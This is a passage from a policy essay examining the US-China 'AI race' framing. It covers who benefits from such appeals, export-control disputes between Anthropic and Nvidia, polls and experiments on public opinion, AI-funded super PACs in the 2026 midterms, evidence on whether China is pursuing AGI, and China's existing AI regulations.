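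Investors profit indirectly, through the companies they invest in. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. His firm paid for a website opposing California's safety-testing bill, SB 1047, and has since helped to fund election campaigns. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly after publishing it, he launched a hedge fund that mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly came to manage over $1.5 billion.

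### Politicians, agencies and their advisers

Elected officials gain an argument that works on both parties. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described "an open secret in DC" to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, cited the rivalry to argue against what he called European-style regulation. According to Lawfare, Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, warned that a country behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere".

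President Biden used the same rivalry to spend money. After Congress blocked much of his social programme, he found that competition with China could carry expensive industrial policy instead, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, passed with votes from both parties. (Lawmakers may simply have thought it a good law, of course.)

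Security agencies gain money and willing suppliers. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, warned of China's ambitions and called on technology companies to work with the military, which many of their employees didn't want to do. Google had barred the use of its AI in weapons after staff protests in 2018. It dropped that ban in February 2025, a year after OpenAI amended its policy to allow military use. The AI Now Institute connects such changes to the government increasingly treating AI as a security matter.

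Think tanks depend on grants and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded two of the most influential ones in this debate, CSET and RAND, whose researchers helped to shape Biden's policy. The foundation's main concern was reducing catastrophic risks rather than China. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account, says that the idea of advanced computing as a chokepoint first became popular among people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

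Someone who thinks any developer might lose control of a powerful system could warn about China to get limits on chips adopted, since the limits would slow down at least some developers. This motive is plausible but not documented. The foundation did have a connection to a company with a stake, since its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article. Transformer's editor co-wrote *When the chips are down* with three others. The foundation has therefore funded both institutions that helped to build the case for chip controls and the publication that criticises the race story, so tracing the funding doesn't settle the argument.

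### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic and Nvidia agree that the United States must beat China in AI. Anthropic concludes that the country should keep its best chips from China, while Nvidia concludes that it should sell China more of them.

Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes a policy paper in which Anthropic calls access to advanced chips the critical bottleneck and sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States locks in its lead in computing power; in the other, authoritarian governments set the rules for AI.

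Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to allow sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's restrictions but that Trump's Commerce Department had blocked. Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if China has none, and Trump lifted the ban. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the sales endangered America's economic and military edge.

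Each position suits the company that holds it. The licensing requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip led to a charge of several billion dollars for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic sells access to models, so it loses no chip sales to the controls, which hold back Chinese developers who might compete with it. OpenAI has much the same interests and also asked for strict controls. But interests and opinions don't match perfectly. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger controls, though all three develop AI models.

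To get from "beat China" to a policy on chips, each company has to add two claims. The first is what winning means. For Anthropic it means having the most capable systems, and for Nvidia it means the widest use of American technology, the same two goals that divided the Biden and Trump administrations. The second is how soon Chinese developers could replace Nvidia's chips. If that would take years, export controls slow China down, but if Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly, the controls give them a protected market, as an opinion piece in Fair Observer argues.

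The evidence on the second claim is awkward for both companies. Phenomenal World presents DeepSeek's R1 model as a dilemma for supporters of controls: either DeepSeek managed without the restricted chips, so the controls don't matter, or it got them illegally, so the controls don't work. But this tests whether controls stop China. Controls that delayed a rival by a year would fail that test but still be worth having if a year's lead mattered as much as Anthropic thinks.

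Nvidia's theory faced a different problem, because China can't become dependent on chips that its own government won't let it buy. Lutnick's remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. VOA reports that Washington has since allowed some sales of a stronger chip, the H200, under licence.

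So the premise that America must beat China doesn't settle American policy even on chips, where one might expect it to be most useful. In May 2025, David Sacks drew yet another conclusion from it, citing the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. An official who hears the premise from a lobbyist therefore learns very little about whether to grant the request. That decision depends on claims about chip supply, smuggling and the value of a lead, at least some of which the official can check.

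The dispute does not show that the premise is false. Two doctors can agree that a patient is ill and prescribe opposite treatments. Nor does it show that the two companies' cases are equally good, or that either company is pretending. People with neither chips nor models to sell have taken both sides. The former officials who wrote to Lutnick wanted the controls kept, while the consultancy American Global Strategies, in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, thinks that heavy-handed attempts to slow China are likely to backfire. (Consultancies have clients, so that isn't a perfectly disinterested opinion.)

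### Can a speaker who gains still be right?

People who make these appeals can gain from them and still be right. A company that sells vaccines gains when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. Albergotti defended Wang's proposals this way, calling it "a huge mistake" to see them only as self-interested hype.

People can also acquire a financial stake because of what they already believe. Somebody who thinks competition with China will decide the century has a reason to go into defence work or buy shares in power companies. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the nuclear weapons laboratory, and had long warned that Chinese progress in AI could make war more likely. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he launched his fund. He may have expected to profit from fear, but an investor who sincerely believed the essay would have made the same investments.

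Interests still matter, because outsiders often can't check what the companies tell them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Wang wrote in his letter, without citing a source, that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI. The two figures measure different things, so both may be correct, but a member of Congress would struggle to verify either. The sensible response is to get an independent estimate, and to insist on one when the speaker's request depends on the number.

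Readers can also check whether a speaker accepts conclusions that go against their own interests. OpenAI does this to a small extent in its comments, where it accepts that data centres abroad should meet security requirements, which would be a real expense. But for safety testing at home, it offers only voluntary cooperation and asks for legal protection in return.

Wang has since given a very different warning. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* reported that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025 and made him its chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He finds it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, or of AI that improves itself without limits. He says it is lazy of the industry to treat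 superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He writes that the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

The essay is far from ranking leadership above safety. It would also be an odd thing to publish to please an employer that is trying to build superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari promptly reposted the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

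The next day's follow-up was more favorable to Meta. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang praised the company for delaying its Muse model for months and cited Zuckerberg's call for all developers to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improving AI. Using computing power this way would suit a company with billions of customers. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that the essay itself leaves open whether Meta's approach is part of the default path.

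Wang may have changed his mind because the models improved, because he changed jobs, or both. He may also have believed what he said each time. Knowing his reasons would not show how close behind China was in January 2025, or whether people can control a superintelligence.

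## Do these appeals persuade the public?

People who make these appeals spend a lot of money trying to win public support, but it isn't clear that they have persuaded many people. Most Americans say their country should lead in AI, but most also want safety rules, usually even when pollsters tell them the rules would slow development. There is little evidence that messages about China change people's opinions, and the most direct experiment dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

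### An experiment with three messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe that experiment in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read one further message.

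The nationalist message combined rivalry with an appeal to unity. People read that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI research to stay ahead of China, and to work with American technology companies, particularly on military systems. They also read a quotation from a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project and thought China was "on a path to getting there first".

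A second group read that an arms race might lead both countries to rush to deploy military systems they could not fully understand or control. This could cause catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The group also read a quotation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read a "common humanity" message with the same warning but with quotations from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but also thought that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

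Everyone then rated two policies on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message | Invest in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
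|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the message about the risks of an arms race had a statistically clear effect on support for military investment, which it lowered. People who read the nationalist message were slightly less supportive of military investment than people who read nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. The common humanity message made no clear difference either. None of the three messages clearly changed support for cooperation.

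Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the web version of the chapter, gives the size of that one effect as 27%, which is easy to misread. The full report's tables imply that the average answer fell from about 0.61 in the control group to about 0.45, and that drop of roughly a sixth of a point is 27% of 0.61. Agreement fell by only three percentage points, and disagreement rose by six. A percentage is an odd way to express the change in the average, because zero on this scale is only the middle answer. If the control group had averaged 0.1, the same shift would have come out at about 170%.

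Even this modest effect may not be reliable. The arms-race and common humanity messages contained the same warning word for word and differed only in their quotations, yet one lowered support for military investment and the other did not. Perhaps the words "World War Three" caused the whole difference, but it could also be due to chance. Testing three messages on two policies makes six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would be statistically significant.

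The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so the null result for the nationalist message concerns only what a nationalist argument adds once people already have the race in mind. The experiment had no comparison group without rivalry framing, and the shared introduction may already have produced some of the effect expected from the nationalist message. Reading one short text is also a poor proxy for years of exposure to speeches and headlines. Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

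People's support for outspending China on military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a slightly stronger but still very weak correlation of −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of an arms race. Most respondents apparently did not think they had to choose between the two policies, even though each statement spelled out its policy's downside.

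### More recent evidence on messages

Short messages can change opinions about AI regulation. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The experiment did not test messages about a foreign rival.

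The rivalry message comes closest to success in a poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, which reports that US opinion on rapid AI development shifted after respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The shift may not outlast the interview, and a campaign group has reasons to publicise such a result. But the poll also suggests that the public is receptive to at least one premise of these appeals. In it, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

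The effect of fear is uncertain. In a pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, only 42 participants read a scenario of national conflict driven by AI. Their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would ever agree to a robust pause in AI development rose from 13% to 19%. This fits the idea that a vivid danger makes people think more about cooperation, but the estimates reflect what participants expected, not what they wanted.

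*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study in nine countries, gives a reason to doubt that fear reliably leads to caution. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that this may reflect a security dilemma, in which people worry about AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own side to have it. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that frightening people makes them support military AI. Still, when campaigners describe how terrible an AI arms race would be, some listeners may conclude that their country had better win it.

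### What pollsters ask

Opinion polls show what people think after years of hearing such appeals, but not whether the appeals changed anyone's mind. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) each report a large survey that asked about leadership alone. Other pollsters made people choose between some form of caution and either speed or leadership. Swartz (2026) describes one such poll, by his firm Change Research, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Vigers and Lall report one by Gallup in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and TIME published one by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates "a more cautious path". Public First, a London consultancy, also posed the choice.

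| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it, from 0 to 10, that the US leads the world in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
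| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% for rules; 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 people | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be first? | 75% of each party for the careful approach |
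| Public First | Americans | Stay at the technological frontier, or develop responsibly even if countries like China take the lead? | 43% for the frontier; 35% for responsible development |

Support for American leadership was 72% in a RAND survey and 43% in a Pew survey a year later, but the difference probably reflects how the answers were counted rather than a collapse in support. RAND's figure includes everyone above the midpoint of the scale, while Pew's includes only the top two answers. Adding the people who told Pew that leadership was "somewhat important" raises its total to 77%, and counting only the RAND respondents who rated leadership 8 or more out of 10 lowers RAND's to 57%. In both surveys, most Americans want their country to lead, and a smaller group, perhaps half, feels strongly about it.

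RAND asked whether the public shares the administration's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes". The survey question doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a person can rate leadership 9 out of 10 without agreeing to give anything up for it. To succeed, Trump's November appeal would have to persuade people to accept weaker rules.

In RAND's analysis, people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that many Americans value leadership more because of the technology's opportunities than because of rivalry with China. Fear of China also did not stop people from using Chinese products. After DeepSeek released R1, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

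### Wanting the lead and the rules

When pollsters ask people to weigh AI safety against leadership, most find a majority for safety. Swartz reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even if it might mean losing the lead over China, although they were less keen than Democrats and independents. He writes of "a majority" without giving the percentage. A Change Research survey in March 2025 similarly found that a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive, though a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

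Those two majorities don't contradict each other. Politicians and companies claim that rules would make the country lose its lead, but voters may not believe them. Voters may also think that trustworthy AI is a large part of leading, or they may want both things and know which they would give up first if forced to choose. Americans are not unusual among the countries supposedly in the race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of seven countries in which support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

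Wording still makes a large difference. Gallup found the most lopsided result, 80% to 9%, with a question that did not name China and offered "rules for AI safety and data security", which few people would object to. (Gallup's partner, a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project, is not an obvious advocate of slowing down, since its founder, Eric Schmidt, chaired the NSCAI.) The AI Policy Institute described its careful option as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. People worried about China could choose that option without setting their worry aside, so the question barely tests the trade-off.

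Public First's question was worded in a way that favored the other side. It named China and explicitly said that China might take the lead. People chose between staying at the frontier, which doesn't sound reckless, and "responsible development", which is vaguer than a rule against something dangerous. With this wording, more people chose the frontier (43% to 35%), but neither option had a majority.

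Naming China may make people less cautious, but these polls can't establish that. Change Research named China too and found a majority for stricter rules, and the polls also differ in their dates, samples and options. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one. Sponsors matter too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey commissioned in March 2026 by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that wants copyright protection from AI companies. In it, AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The result agrees with most of the others, but the coalition probably wouldn't have publicised the opposite result.

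In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% called them equal, and a third weren't sure. These figures measure opinion rather than the actual gap, but they differ from Trump's claim that China is a year behind. Americans held a similar view in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe asked half of their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. China came out slightly ahead. The view is also common in other countries. In a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people, which The Next Web covers in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead.

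Pew's breakdown by group gives no sign that people who think China is ahead care more about American leadership, which suggests that telling people they are behind is not enough to make them want to catch up. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41% to 31%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (36% to 50%). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% considered leadership that important, against 26% of those under 30. These are group averages, and the pattern could look different among individuals.

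### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 look like a chance to test these appeals with real money and real votes. Two networks funded by the AI industry took part, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The rival network, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and received $40 million from Anthropic. (It is not the polling consultancy Public First. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections.)

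For the most part, though, voters did not see an argument about AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI at all. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and told each party's voters what they wanted to hear. Money from Leading the Future paid for an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and for one in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's groups did much the same. It is therefore hard to judge from these campaigns whether arguments about China persuade voters.

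The choice of races makes it even harder to tell whether the appeals persuaded voters. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. He and the observers he interviewed think the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that spending in safe seats wins the goodwill of candidates who will almost certainly be in Congress. Either way, a donor who backs likely winners will have a good record regardless of the message in its advertisements.

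The super PACs did poorly in contested races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which shows that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost both houses of Congress that night, and the Republican candidates backed by a group that favours AI safety lost too.

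The election that came closest to a vote on AI policy was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of the most capable models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan, whose figures add up to slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found. Bores finished second, but the opponents of regulation did not defeat his position, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters never had to choose between safety and speed.

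On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes were at least about AI, and the industry has long argued that America needs data centres to stay ahead of China. That argument evidently did not persuade enough voters. But these voters would have had to live near the data centres, and they could have opposed them because of electricity bills or the loss of farmland without having any opinion about China.

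## Is the rival really racing, and how far behind is it?

Many Americans think that China is ahead in AI, while Trump and his officials say that it is behind. Both groups tend to assume that the two countries are running the same race. But "we are in a race with China" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

1. China competes in AI. This is true, and hardly anyone disputes it.
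2. China's government is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. Most of the public evidence points the other way, though some of it is ambiguous.
3. China is close behind. Its best public models probably trail by months rather than years, but analysts disagree about what a lead of that size is worth.
4. China has no safety rules. This is false, although its rules leave out some of the gravest risks.

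A government that believed only that China competes in AI might fund more research or train more engineers, but it would have no particular reason to skip a safety test. Arguments against caution depend on the other three claims.

### Competing, but for what?

Chinese companies make some of the world's best models and give many of them away. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, credits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the global standard for open models, which anyone can download and run. Their success led OpenAI and other American companies to change their decisions about openness.

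American officials often talk about an AI race without specifying what the winner would gain. In a clip replayed in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a group of analysts who think the two countries disagree about what AI is good for. One of them is Eric Schmidt, whose commission gave the race official backing in 2021. He and Selina Xu now argue that AGI is distracting American technology firms while China concentrates on near-term applications.

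Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* presents China as competing in several contests at once. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by Transformer, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration. If he is right, China could win an important contest without ever leading in the most capable models. A few extra months of testing before the release of a frontier model would do little to hurt America's chances in a contest to put AI into more factories.

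### Does Beijing want AGI first?

The best-known case that the rival is not really racing is Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," Ó hÉigeartaigh writes. He concludes, more cautiously than his title suggests, that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

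Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing for a decisive strategic advantage. That claim assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research, and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He accepts that such a point may come. A race to AGI does exist, he says, but mostly between American companies.

Official Chinese plans support him. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with the country's demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals five years from now. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably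 not enough to reach it.

Funding also suggests a gap between Chinese and American companies. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap, because it sets a start-up against the main backer of one of America's richest AI companies. Alibaba, which also wants AGI, can pay for research out of its other businesses. Still, nobody seems to claim that Chinese companies spend as much as American ones.

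Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which the publication considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is good evidence against a single government project, but weak evidence about whether Chinese companies are racing. Washington has not pooled American companies' chips either, and those companies are still widely seen as racing.

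The treatment of open models seems to me more telling, though it would be better to let the fact speak: Beijing champions them.

A government that hoped to gain lasting dominance by reaching AGI first would be unlikely to encourage its companies to publish their best models for Americans to download. But openness suits a follower, and Beijing could change its policy if a Chinese company took the lead.

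There is also evidence that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues add two signs of government interest. The first is an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics, which they attribute to the government, though their footnote cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China. The second is a Reuters report that the authorities told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that Americans might press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. Trump has also said that Xi is "all-in" on AI.

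All of this evidence, including the description of Xi as "all-in", fits both a government that wants AGI first and one that simply thinks AI is important. A country that wanted its factories full of robots would also finance robotics and worry about losing its experts.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown think tank, pose a more serious challenge. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say China is backing several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most likely to work.

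Transformer reports much the same opinion among Chinese scientists but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and so does not share Silicon Valley's idea of the race. But if robots in factories are a route to AGI, then putting AI into factories is partly an AGI policy, and its practical focus is not evidence that Beijing has other priorities. The two accounts are compatible if China is pursuing AGI without treating it as a sprint. CSET's argument is evidence that China is pursuing AGI, but not that Beijing expects to get there first or believes the winner would dominate the world.

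Official language may also be changing, since the AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI but the later Five-Year Plan does. One cautious phrase in a long plan is weak evidence, but people who rely on AGI's absence from the earlier document should take the later one into account.

Other analysts do describe a race between the two governments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. This is Späth's view of the stakes, and a government may not share it.

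Aschenbrenner's version was a forecast. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he warned that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues also predict a race to AGI between the US and China, without endorsing one.

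The same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall returned to the question in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, at least not to the same degree, and they think China is not obviously behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. But they think China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that a race is under way. Aschenbrenner also allows that China could start racing later, so they disagree with him mainly about whether an American sprint would prepare for that or help to cause it.

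### Two Manhattan Projects

The Manhattan Project comes up twice in the case for a race to AGI. Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had started an AGI version, and in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that America start one.

Altman's claim comes second-hand from the *New Yorker*, and no evidence of the project has become public. If it existed, it would have been running for nine years, about three times as long as the original Manhattan Project took to produce a bomb. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign in 2025 of major investment in such a project, though a secret one is hard to rule out completely. Altman may have been referring to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, but that plan was public and covered the whole AI industry.

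The commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to a passage from its annual report quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. This recommendation to Washington is not evidence of what Beijing is doing, but readers can easily take it that way because a race implies a rival. The journalist Garrison Lovely made the criticism directly in an essay that November titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race".

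Whether Lovely is right depends partly on the programme's purpose. A country might want AGI early for its own sake, or as insurance in case a rival starts racing later. Neither reason requires China to be racing now. But a programme meant as insurance can prompt the rival to race, since a Chinese official who read the commission's proposal would have better evidence that the US is racing than the commission's readers have that China is.

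The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Allied investigators had learned, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

### How large is the gap?

American officials disagree about how far behind China is. Trump has put it about a year behind. In another clip that Brookings replays, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is second and "trailing substantially". Both men conclude that America must protect its lead. If that conclusion follows whether the lead is small or large, the argument depends little on the size of the gap.

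Outside analysts mostly describe a gap of months. Späth describes a "rubber band" pattern in which open models catch up within months whenever the leading companies pull ahead. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of the American models, with a gap that varies a little over time.

A gap "in months" usually means the time between an American model reaching some test score and a rival model matching it, so its size depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long a hacking task a model can complete without help. A rival model could come close on the index but lag well behind on hacking, which a defence ministry might care about more. Comparisons between open and closed models are only a stand-in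 for comparisons between China and America, because some open models are American and companies in both countries have models they haven't released.

How the follower catches up also matters. Späth expects the future of the rubber band to depend on a contest between companies protecting their best models and others trying to replicate them more cheaply. To the extent that the follower catches up by copying, it needs a leader to copy, so a narrow gap is weak evidence that it could take the lead, and it would also slow down if the leader did. Chinese developers do plenty of original work, so copying explains at most part of the narrow gap.

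The value of a few months' lead is harder to judge than its length. Armies already use AI, and their gains depend on how well they use it. Späth describes how the Pentagon's Maven system, using Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. An army that has built its planning around last year's model could easily do better than one that has just received a newer model and doesn't know how to use it.

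Späth's two main findings are also in tension. He says that being first is decisive between the United States and China, but that everyone else can get good enough AI from open models within months. If the advantage fades that quickly, it isn't obvious why being first would be decisive between the two leaders.

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress compounds and any lead can only grow, so even a small one becomes impossible to close. The Lowy Institute's author doubts this, and expects Chinese developers to follow closely even if an American company builds superintelligence, much as other countries followed America in building nuclear weapons. People who agree that China is six months behind can therefore still disagree about whether this is an emergency.

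### Does China have guardrails?

Trump's statement that China has no AI rules is the easiest of these claims to check. China has issued binding rules on AI for years, mostly through its internet regulator.

| Rules | In force since | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Registering algorithms that can sway public opinion; letting users switch off personalised suggestions |
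| "Deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Labelling of realistic synthetic media; checks on users' identities |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Content, training data and, for services that can sway opinion, a security assessment |
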